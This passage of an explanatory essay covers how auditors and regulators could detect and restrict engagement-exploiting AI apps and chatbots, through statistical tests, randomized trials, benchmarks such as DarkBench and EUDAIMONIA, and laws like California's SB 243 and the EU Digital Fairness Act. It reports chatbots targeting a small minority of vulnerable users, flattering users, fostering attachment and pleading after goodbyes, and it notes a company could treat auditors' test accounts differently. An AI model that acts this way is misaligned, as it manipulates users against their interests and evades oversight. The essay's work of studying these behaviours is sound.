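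With many users, some will be this unlucky by chance. If 10,000 students each chose the exercises 30 times in a fair app, about 37 would collect 2 or fewer. Averages are more informative, because the average for 100 such students should almost always fall between 7.1 and 7.9.

Averaging across people can also reveal hiding that is too mild to see in one person's record. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' results for RaCaS imply that people found roughly 6.5 of the other button's 25 rewards in about 30 presses. That is about 0.21 rewards per press, compared with 0.27 on the target. It would not be suspicious for one person to find 6 or 7 rewards, but an average of 6.5 across 262 people would be very unlikely if the rewards were placed at random.

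RaCaS left some of these rewards until the final trials, so a total for the whole session doesn't show how few rewards people could find earlier. An auditor should check early and late turns separately.

### Choices that respond to earlier rewards

The calculation assumes that the student would have chosen the same 30 turns wherever the bonuses fell. But people return to what has rewarded them, and this can make a fair system look exploitative.

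Suppose each exercise has a 25% chance of a bonus, and every student tries one. Those who get no bonus stop, and the rest continue. All the students who tried exactly once will have no bonuses, even though the app treated them fairly. Similarly, students who chose the exercises only 30 times may have done so because they were unlucky early on, so an auditor who examines only those students may be selecting the unlucky ones.

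The auditor can solve this by keeping every student in the analysis and scoring each choice against the chance of a bonus at that moment. With a 25% chance, an exercise that brings a bonus scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that doesn't scores −0.25. Three in four students score −0.25 on their first try and stop. The fourth scores 0.75 and continues, with an expected score of zero on each later turn. The average over all students is zero, as it should be for a fair app. If the app always places exactly 25 bonuses, the auditor must recalculate the chance before each turn by dividing the bonuses left by the turns left.

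Most real products don't advertise a chance of reward, so the auditor needs another baseline, which randomization can provide. On a randomly chosen 5% of turns, the company could ignore its forecasts and let a lottery decide whether the exercises carry a bonus, with the chance set at the app's average rate. Students wouldn't know which turns these were, so earlier bonuses would affect their choices equally on both kinds of turn. If 25% of the exercises they chose on lottery turns carried bonuses, but only 8% on ordinary turns did, the app would be timing bonuses for when students were less likely to choose the exercises.

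This would not prove that the company had done anything wrong, because the app may hold back bonuses on easy exercises, which this group of students prefers. The auditor could test this by comparing exercises of equal difficulty and checking whether the app's code uses a forecast of the student's choice.

### Finding a small minority

A system that exploits only a few users is much harder to catch. Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce a chatbot that targets 2% of its simulated users. An auditor would need to sample 149 users at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one target, since the chance that a sample of n users contains none is 0.98ⁿ. Even then, the auditor may not notice anything odd about one person in 149.

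Average use is even less likely to reveal the problem. If the system raises use by 50% among the people it targets and nobody else's use changes, the overall average rises by 0.02 × 50%, or 1%. App use varies widely from person to person, and if the standard deviation is as large as the average, a randomized experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

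If the researchers knew in advance which users were vulnerable, 63 people per group would be enough. A screen for vulnerable users would help much less. With the accuracy of Quebec's gambling screen, only about 6% of the people it flagged would actually be vulnerable. Average use among flagged people would rise by 3%, so each group would need about 17,000 of them. Hardly anyone except a company with millions of users could run a test that large.

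Matched conversations need fewer people. The auditor sends the same request twice and changes one detail, such as whether the user says they live alone and trust the chatbot more than their friends. If the advice changes across many such pairs, that detail is the cause. But the auditor has to guess which detail matters. Williams and colleagues compare their trained models to ones with a backdoor, which misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. Nobody planted the trigger in their experiments, so nobody could have told an auditor what to look for.

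Treating users differently can also be good for them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 scripted conversations each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and refused outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, and the study counted how many refusals it took before the chatbot stopped recommending help. All four Claude models were among the least persistent. Persistence is usually good in this situation, so a test that penalized every chatbot for persisting after a refusal would wrongly favour those that stopped recommending help soonest.

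### Comparing a model with and without engagement training

The clearest way to test whether engagement training causes overuse is to train the same model twice. OpenAI's comparison of candidate ChatGPT models couldn't isolate the cause because the version that brought people back differed from the others in several ways. A cleaner experiment would have four steps:

1. Start with one model and finish its training in two ways that differ only in whether the score includes engagement.
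2. Randomly assign consenting users to the two versions for two months, and let them use the chatbot as much as they like.
3. Record how much they use it, whether they get what they came for, how much they enjoy it, and whether they accept an offer of a limit.
4. Switch everyone to the version without engagement training, and see how long any difference in use lasts.

The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

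| Use | Enjoyment and usefulness | Demand for limits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Same | Engagement training made a better product |
| Higher | Same or lower | Higher | The training produced overuse |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | People like the product but use it more than they want |
| Same | Same | Same | The training had little effect, or affected only a few people |

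The researchers should choose these measures before they see any results. Otherwise a company could report only that people used the new version more and call that a success.

A result in the second row would still leave open whether the training worked through reward learning or through persuasion, for example if the chatbot exaggerated how much people's projects depended on it. As with flattery, researchers could tell the two apart by correcting the false belief and checking whether the extra use continued.

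### Removing one feature

A company that can't train a model twice can remove one feature for randomly chosen users. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) illustrates this approach with a seven-week comparison of a basic nutrition chatbot, an intermediate version, and one with the full set of language-model functions. People with the full version used it on significantly more days than people with the basic one, while the intermediate version made no notable difference. Use fell over time in every group.

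The extra days aren't evidence that the full version exploited people, because they may have returned for useful advice. The researchers tracked users' moods and found no significant differences between the groups. To look for exploitation, they would also have needed to ask whether people used the chatbot more than they wanted to.

Testing a feature by removing it can give misleading results for heavy users. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalysed Instagram data like Lindström's. Among 1,836 users, occasional posters posted again sooner after a post that got more likes, but likes had little influence on frequent posters. The difference was small, and the measure was partly circular, since frequent posters always post again soon.

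Anderson and Wood therefore observed Facebook users as likes came in, and asked them how automatic posting felt. Reactions again led occasional posters to post sooner, but not habitual posters, even though the habitual posters also said they cared about other people's reactions. The researchers also studied a 2007 redesign that made posts more prominent on Facebook. Occasional posters began posting more after the change, while frequent posters had their routine disrupted.

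If Facebook removed likes and its heaviest users kept posting, likes might still have built the habit years earlier. A company should therefore include new users in the experiment and vary the feature from their first day.

Another explanation is that heavy posters get so many likes that a few more or fewer hardly matter to them. In that case they would still be posting for the likes, and would slow down if the likes disappeared. Testing whether people have stopped caring about a reward requires changing its value.

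### Devaluation tests

A devaluation test measures whether a person or animal keeps working for a reward after it has lost its value. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat can then press the lever again, usually without getting food, so that it can't learn anything new from the food. If it presses less, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing has become a habit that the lever triggers.

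Animal studies have found that long training makes habits more likely. The evidence from people is much weaker. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos for either one day or three days, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

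In some of these studies, many people kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day. The researchers suggested that the task created habits very quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that some of these people still wanted the snack and knew they could save it for later.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with money, so pressing for the devalued reward now meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour. The other 36 adjusted less, but most still pressed less for the devalued reward than before. Longer training didn't produce more habits. The less responsive group included 44% of students with one day of training and 23% of those with three days.

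Students who kept pressing also tended to rate the devalued reward higher (a correlation of 0.32). The researchers found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28, in data from two of the earlier studies. People who seemed to be acting out of habit often still valued the reward or had misunderstood the instructions.

A related test, contingency degradation, changes the action's effect so that pressing the button prevents the reward from arriving. Someone who keeps pressing appears to be acting out of habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test doesn't solve the problem.

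An AI company could still run a devaluation test if it learned from these failures. Suppose an app gives coins for flashcards and gems for listening exercises, and both can buy a free month. The company tells a random half of its users that coins no longer buy anything, and tells the other half the same about gems. It checks that each person understands and asks how much they still want each reward. It then hides both rewards for a week and compares how much people use the two kinds of exercise.

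If people who no longer want coins do fewer flashcards, the coins had been motivating them. If they do as many as before, they may have a habit, or they may find flashcards useful. Neither result establishes exploitation, since a learner can be glad to have a habit. But a user who no longer wants the reward, gets nothing else from the exercise and keeps doing it would be a strong candidate for a case of exploitation.

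In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) found no devaluation studies of gambling disorder. They suggest that random wins might hinder habits, which may form more easily when outcomes are predictable, though the excitement of placing a bet is fairly predictable. If they are right, a dependable chatbot could produce stronger habits than a slot machine.

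A company could also measure behaviour from its logs. In a study by Ferrari and colleagues, 60 students who had never played slots played 200 spins in each of three sessions. With practice they spun faster and changed their bets less often, as people forming a habit might. But they also paused longer after large wins, so the wins still affected them. Nobody has yet checked whether the speed and rigidity of play match the results of a devaluation test.

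Research cited in the same review found that past frequency predicts future gambling better than satisfaction does. This could be because people's gambling no longer depends on whether they enjoy it, but it could also reflect a social routine, such as playing bingo every Thursday because that is when friends go.

### Benchmarks for engagement-seeking replies

A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, is much cheaper than a trial with people. Several benchmarks now score replies that seem designed to keep users talking or make them attached.

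*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in an average of 77% of replies to the prompts for this behaviour, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

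The label overstates what the test measures, because Kran and colleagues scored friendliness in single replies, not whether users came back. They also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 77% is not the rate in ordinary conversations. They could not test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and the models they tested are now old.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more natural messages. It drew on real conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share for its 969 opening messages; 322 were unchanged and 647 were rewritten versions of similar messages. It checked the replies against nine rules. One prohibits "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others cover flattery, invented personal experiences and offering the chatbot as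 a replacement for human company.

The results for 26 models show rapid change. Over 19 months, the rate at which xAI's Grok models broke the rules fell from 67.3% of checks to 13.8%, the lowest of any model. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general ability. Giving a model more time to reason made no difference in the one case the researchers tested.

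A developer could have trained a model on the opening messages, which became public in May 2026, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest rates on these conversations, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so their improvement isn't limited to the published messages. The rates were higher than on the opening messages partly because a model could break each rule in any of several replies.

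These percentages also describe difficult cases, because the researchers applied a rule to a message only if at least one older model had broken it in reply to that message. An overall rate can hide a worse result on one behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower overall rate than its predecessors, but it failed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 to say that it was an AI when users seemed to treat it as a person.

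Most of these tests use another AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play four people who grew gradually more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. In control conversations, the same people showed no growing attachment. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, and two judges scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment).

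According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more when the simulated user expressed attachment, dependence and a belief in the chatbot's humanity all at once. But the second judge, GPT-5.2, gave different results on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in seven the direction of the effect differed.

The judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score. If a model keeps a clear boundary in the control conversation and gives a neutral reply under pressure, one judge scores these 0 and 1 and finds an effect, while the other scores both 1 and finds none. The judges still ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any effect. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the simulated users, so the users and the main judge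 may have shared blind spots.

*CogManip* (2026) is broader and scores 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in conversations of four exchanges. Its user is simulated, as in the study by Singh and colleagues, and none of these benchmarks follows real people, who could develop a habit or regret the time they spent chatting. Huang and colleagues say that a broken rule indicates behaviour that earlier research links to risk, but does not demonstrate harm.

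Benchmarks are therefore most useful for comparing versions of a model. If engagement hooks become much more common after a round of training, the developer has good reason to run a trial with people before releasing the new version. A low score is less informative, because a chatbot could avoid every prohibited phrase and still learn to give its best answers just as a user was losing interest.

### What auditors can do without company data

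Outside auditors can run scripted tests on public products and repeat them whenever a new version appears. The researchers who studied replies to suicidal users compared older and newer versions of five model lines this way and found that the large changes were in OpenAI's models. Auditors should test the app as well as the underlying model, because the app adds instructions, memory and notifications.

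They can also ask users to donate their conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, after adjusting for how far along it already was. Engagement training might reward this kind of pattern. But people who are falling in love with a chatbot also talk to it for longer, whatever it says, and 19 people who came forward because of harm can't represent users in general.

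Surveys that follow people over time can reach more typical users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later, while using it for companionship made no significant difference. It also linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. As in the bank's study of gamblers, a third factor, such as a bereavement, could explain both the companionship and the lower wellbeing.

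Outsiders can test causes by randomizing anything that users control. They could pay volunteers to let a coin toss decide whether to turn off notifications, clear the chatbot's memory or choose its candid personality for a month. The volunteers could donate their logs, rate their enjoyment each week, and say at the end which setting they want to keep. Outsiders could also study updates that reach some countries before others, much as Anderson and Wood used Facebook's redesign.

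Hidden rewards are the hardest sign to detect from outside, because a reward that someone never found doesn't appear in that person's log. An auditor could partly solve this by giving two test accounts the same history, then having one choose the exercises and the other the chat on the same turn. The results would show what the app had placed behind each choice. If the app also uses chance, the auditor would need many pairs of accounts. A company that recognised the test accounts could also treat them differently from real users.

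Even a perfect outside test can't reveal why a company kept a feature. The best evidence of the reason is in the company's training scores, A/B tests and records of rejected versions.

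## Which design rules carry over to AI systems

Gambling regulators rarely wait for proof that a feature exploits players. Britain introduced its slot rules as a package, and its Gambling Commission could not tell afterwards which of them had worked. Legislators could also regulate AI systems without waiting for proof, but gambling rules are written for products with a stake, fixed odds and a clear win or loss, and a chatbot has none of these. Its answers vary because people's questions vary, and it adapts to each person, often because they want it to. Some gambling rules would need only small changes to fit chatbots, but others would ban much of what makes chatbots useful.

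### Adaptive odds

If Britain's ban on adaptive games were applied literally to AI, it would cover a tutor that sets an easier exercise after three wrong answers, because the tutor raises the chance of success in response to earlier results. It would also cover a feed that shows more cooking videos to someone who watches them. Users would lose personalization, which is why many of them use these services.

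A narrower rule would stop companies from timing rewards based on predictions that a user is about to leave. Suppose a language app gives bonus points on 25% of exercises, but raises the chance to 60% when it predicts that a learner will quit. The rule would forbid the increase but still let the app offer easier exercises to struggling learners. Learners who would have welcomed the extra push would lose it. The rule could also require the app to log each time it uses facts about a person to decide what to offer, as Nevada requires for slot machines.

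The comparison with slot machines fails when a system has no separate forecast to inspect. A model trained to lengthen sessions might learn to save its best material for when people lose interest, even if none of its code refers to people leaving. An inspector would then have to compare the timing of its rewards with random timing. A clause in an early version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is the closest legislators have come to such a rule.

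### Honest results and false celebrations

British operators must display results honestly and, according to the Gambling Commission, tell players about their chances before they commit any money. A chatbot has no house edge to publish. Its developer could report how often the code it writes runs on the first try, but that rate depends heavily on what people ask for.

The rule works much better for facts that a system can check, such as whether a booking went through or a friend really sent a message. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would prohibit fake notifications outright. Users would lose nothing of value from that ban. But nobody can tell from a log whether a chatbot's advice about a marriage was good, so the rule can't cover most of what people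 discuss with companion chatbots.

The ban on celebrating losses has a close equivalent in programming, where a chatbot shouldn't announce success when its code has just failed the user's tests. Elsewhere it is hard to say what counts as a loss, because there is no stake or payout to compare. Someone who shares a first poem may want warmth more than an accurate review, and a strict rule against praise would take that away.

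British slots also show how companies could get around a ban on particular words. Many games replaced the winning jingle with another cheerful sound, and a developer could similarly replace a chatbot's "brilliant" with "what a fascinating direction". A better rule would be based on what users come to believe. If people who use the chatbot overestimate how much of its code works, and people who use a plainer version don't, the developer should have to change the chatbot.

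### Pace and breaks

A minimum delay would be a poor rule for chatbots. With a five-second wait before each reply, a programmer who sends 100 messages a day would lose more than eight minutes and probably get nothing in return. The delay would also have little effect on a video feed, since many videos already last longer than five seconds. Britain's ban on autoplay carries over more easily. If each new video required a tap, viewers would have to choose to continue, though this would somewhat irritate them when they are cooking or exercising.

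Chatbot laws use reminders instead of delays. Washington State requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation, then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break.

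The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) put average use of Character.ai at about two hours a day. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. The reminder's main purpose in these laws is to stop people forgetting that they are talking to a machine, which is a different problem from overuse.

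### Pressure after a decision to stop

The gambling rule that carries over best is the ban on encouraging customers to continue after they have decided to stop. A goodbye clearly signals that a user has decided to stop. Experiments show that some AI companions' replies to a goodbye keep people talking, and users would lose very little if a chatbot simply said goodbye back. The rule would need exceptions for users in danger and for practical warnings, such as a reminder about an unsaved file.

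Consumer law has traditionally dealt with decisions to buy, so it doesn't easily cover a user saying goodbye to a free app. The Digital Fairness Act would state that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The proposal would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A court would probably have to decide whether that ban covers a chatbot's single plea to stay or only repeated pop-ups.

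Companies could comply with the rule and still use the same tactic at other times. An AI companion could mention tomorrow's secret five minutes before the user usually leaves, or send a notification the next morning. Many people also close an app without saying goodbye, so the rule would not apply to them.

### Visible time and spending

British gambling sites must show customers their net position for each session and give them easy access to at least three months of account history and a running total of deposits minus withdrawals. A chatbot company could easily show users how much time and money they have spent and how many messages they have sent. The Digital Fairness Act would require games that set prices in virtual currency to show them in real money too.

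A chatbot can't show a net position, because nobody records what the user gained. Someone who used it for forty hours in a month might have written a novel or produced nothing. A more useful display would compare people's use with what they had planned, for example "55 minutes today, and you planned 20". It would take users a few seconds to read and might make them feel a little guilty.

### How test houses certify a game

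Britain doesn't rely on operators' word that their games are random. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires an approved test house, an independent laboratory on the regulator's list, to examine each new game before release. The work has several parts:

- The laboratory runs statistical tests on the random number generator and on the outputs the game derives from it.
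- It checks the game's mathematics and source code against the published rules.
- It plays the game automatically a very large number of times and compares the share of stakes returned with the expected figure. It can also force rare events, such as a jackpot, and it plays some rounds by hand.

The operator then sends the report to the regulator. A later change that affects fairness counts as major and needs new outside testing. The operator can release a minor change after its own checks. Once a year, a test house audits whether the operator classified its changes correctly, and the audit report must include problems the operator has already fixed.

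Operators also monitor games after release. Suppose a slot should return 95% of stakes, and the return on a £1 spin has a standard deviation of £5. Over a million spins, the average return should fall within about half a penny of 95p roughly two-thirds of the time. An average of 93p would be four standard errors too low, so something would almost certainly be wrong.

This system has a large gap because the 2021 strategy leaves operators to do their own testing against the rules on autoplay, speed and false celebrations, which are meant to stop products from exploiting problem gambling. Outside testing covers randomness and fairness, including the ban on substituting near-misses for other losses. A regulator that copied the system for AI would have to extend outside testing to the rules left to operators, because they cover the features most like a chatbot's. An outside tester might have caught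 the cheerful sounds that Myles and colleagues found.

### Why a chatbot is harder to certify

A slot machine has a limited number of possible outcomes, so Dixon and colleagues could analyse every one for Lobstermania. Nobody can list everything that people might type into a chatbot, so a tester has to use samples. To be 95% confident that a companion chatbot pleads with users after fewer than one goodbye in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 goodbyes without a plea, and the result would hold only for goodbyes like the ones in the test.

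An update could then make the result obsolete. The distinction between major and minor changes makes sense for slot machines, since changing the background colour can't alter the odds. But any further training of a language model can alter its behaviour on unrelated topics. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that each looked beneficial alone, and an operator would probably have labelled some of them minor. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions and what it remembers about the user, so the version tested in the laboratory may behave differently from the one people use at home.

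A company could avoid part of the problem by separating the fixed parts of its product from what the model generates. *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 53 games that depend on AI-generated content during play, found that few successful games rely on unrestricted generation. Most combine a model with fixed goals, filters or checks by the game's own software. A test house could certify the fixed parts of a companion app in the traditional way, including its bonus coins, notification schedule and account-deletion page.

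For the generated parts, regulators could rely more on monitoring. Suppose a tested version responded to 2% of goodbyes by pleading with the user to stay. The next 10,000 goodbyes would normally bring about 200 pleas, with a standard deviation of 14. If an update raised that to 300, the company would know within days and could withdraw the update. But monitoring finds only what someone has decided to count, and OpenAI was not counting flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

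### The reward clause in California's SB 243

In 2025 California came close to restricting reinforcement schedules by law. Versions of SB 243 from that spring and summer would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Operators would also have had to take such steps to stop the chatbots urging people to use them more or reply more often. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described the first part as a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule", which closely matches Skinner's idea.

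The Assembly removed the clause in amendments dated 4 September. The table compares the July version with the one that passed, using the list of duties in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) for the latter.

| Subject | July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | Where a reasonable person would be misled, and for known minors, with a reminder every three hours |
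| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Reports on suicidal ideation | Annual | Annual, from July 2027 |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

The Assembly passed the final version by 59 votes to 1, and the governor approved it on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

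No official document explains why the reward clause was removed. The only comment in the floor analysis is that the amendments significantly narrowed the bill. Josh Becker, one of the senators behind the bill, told TechCrunch that the new text avoided requirements that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing" (report carried in AI News' *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2025). The amendments also removed a duty to count how often chatbots brought up suicide, and his remark about paperwork fits that duty better than the reward clause.

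Opponents had already given other reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the clause restricted speech and would fail under the First Amendment. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what every adult could experience. Industry groups objected to the bill's broad definitions, its audits and the right to sue. Even Tech Oversight California, a campaign group that withdrew its support over the amendments, didn't mention the clause. In a letter, its director, Haworth (2025), objected to the loss of audits, weaker protection for minors, new exemptions and the delay in reporting.

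The clause was flawed. The definitions in the committee analyses don't include "reward". The drafters may have meant the special messages and rare responses that some companion apps let users unlock, but a good joke is also a reward, and it's hard to predict which jokes a user will find funny. A chatbot that gave excellent answers on some days and dull ones on others might have broken the rule by accident.

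The rule would also have missed many systems that reward users predictably, such as a companion that flattered them after every message or gave them a gift at nine o'clock every evening. RaCaS, the laboratory program that steered people with a regular pattern, might have broken the rule only when it moved from one stage to the next. The second half of the clause could have caught these cases, but read literally it would also have stopped a language tutor from recommending daily practice.

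A better clause would regulate how companies choose rewards. It could forbid them to use predicted departures, time spent or return visits to decide when a companion chatbot gives a reward. An auditor could check compliance by examining training records and code, and the chatbot could still be funny at irregular intervals. Enforcing such a clause would have required the audits that the same amendments removed.

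### Later state laws

Other states have since gone further than California in some respects. In March 2026, Washington and Oregon both enacted laws that extended regulation to engagement optimization and design (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California's law has no comparable ban on manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). By the spring, Idaho and Nebraska had also passed chatbot laws, and several other states had bills awaiting a governor's signature (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026).

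Washington's ban covers chatbots aimed at minors or used by people the operator knows to be minors. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires operators to take reasonable measures against techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". The bill's original examples included excessive praise and simulated distress, according to OPB's *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (2026). A legal summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC* adds romantic bonds, and purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going.

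This wording is easier to apply than California's lost clause, because a tester can recognise feigned distress in a transcript without knowing its timing. It is also narrower, since a study app that used streaks and bonus points to keep a 15-year-old up until 2 a.m. might not involve an emotional relationship. Adults get the reminders but not this protection, although the companion-app users in the farewell experiments were adults.

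### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. When *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) analysed it the next day, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, had not yet taken positions. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force and would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative parts.

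Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would have to let users switch these features off, and the duty would cover effects a company could reasonably foresee as well as those it designed (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). Including foreseeable effects matters for trained systems because their developers may never have planned the behaviour.

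Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch leaves too much work to users and could end up like cookie banners. The Commission considered turning the features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design preferred to opt in to the features. These respondents already wanted regulation, so their preference is weak evidence of what everyone else wants. Still, people who don't expect to overuse an app have little reason to look for a switch, so the default will probably matter more than the switch.

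An off switch also works better for some features than for others. A company can disable autoplay because it is a separate piece of software. A chatbot's tendency to end every reply with a tempting question may be spread through the whole model, so switching it off might require different instructions or a second model.

The proposal's treatment of vulnerability could also determine how well it protects the small groups that a model might target. It recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or disability, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the circumstances must be grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". A recently bereaved man might qualify. It is less clear that an ordinarily lonely man would, though loneliness is likely to be the most common vulnerability among companion app users.

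### What companies promise

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they add, not out of compulsion.

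OpenAI's promise describes what the company measures, but one of those measures rises with compulsive use as well as with useful help. Anthropic's promise describes how the model should behave, which leaves open what the company measures when it trains the model and chooses between versions. Neither promise guarantees good results, since both companies' models still broke some of the EUDAIMONIA benchmark's rules.

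Companion apps vary too much to judge the industry by any one company's promises. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz answered most goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, while Flourish never did. The company behind Flourish is a public benefit corporation with a stated social purpose, but that legal status doesn't show how the company trains its chatbot.

A promise is easier to verify if it names specific metrics. "We don't optimize for engagement" is vague, but a company could state that neither time spent nor return visits affects its training signals or its choice of which version to release. The promise must cover release decisions because OpenAI's HH version reportedly brought more people back and was chosen for release. An auditor could then check the training settings and A/B test reports, and interview the people who made the decision. If the statement were false, regulators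 could treat it as misleading advertising, which is much harder to do with a general claim to care about users.

### The case against such rules

One objection is that adults should be free to enjoy an absorbing product, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint about SB 243 rests partly on this. The objection is persuasive against a ban on all unpredictable rewards, but much weaker against a rule on goodbyes, which protects the user's decision to leave. Its force against rules on defaults is somewhere in between, because if streaks were off by default, anyone could still turn them on, but some people who would have enjoyed them would never find out.

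American rules must also comply with the First Amendment. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, courts would probably accept a plain factual notice that a chatbot is AI, but requirements to report what chatbots and users say could be harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate controversial speech. Courts could block a requirement to publish figures on sycophancy or emotional replies for the same reason. Rules on notifications, payments and account deletion seem less likely to be blocked.

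Critics also say the evidence is too weak. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category" and says no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "excessive" use could include books and television. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive" and of any law that treats heavy use as proof of harm. But a regulator doesn't need a diagnosis of addiction to act against a feature that people would rather avoid. The randomized experiment on screen-time limits found substantial overuse of social media without such a diagnosis.

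Because the evidence is weak, the case for a rule should depend on how much it would take away from users. Legislators can reasonably ban chatbots now from pleading with users to stay after they say goodbye, because users would lose little if the ban proved unnecessary. A rule that made every feed chronological, or every chatbot forget its users, would remove things people value and should wait for trials. Britain's experience is a reason to introduce such rules for randomly chosen groups first.

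Apple, Google and TikTok have argued that EU law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, since the Commission brought its case against TikTok's design under the Digital Services Act, and the EU's AI Act already restricts some manipulative techniques. However, the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms, and a companion app where people talk to a company's own chatbot may not be one. The new ban would apply to any trader with an online interface. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that proving each case has been too slow to stop it spreading.

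The hardest objection to answer is that the rules can be evaded. California's final law exempts some video games and smart speakers, and Washington's excludes some gaming bots and general virtual assistants, so a company might present its companion as a character in a game. Bans on specific designs also invite substitutes, as happened with slot machine sounds. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add practices to its blacklist without new legislation, and would ban designs that undermine compliance. These powers would help, but they would make it harder for an honest company to know in advance what is legal. They also can't reach someone who downloads an open model and runs a clingy companion at home, because no company is making design choices to increase engagement.
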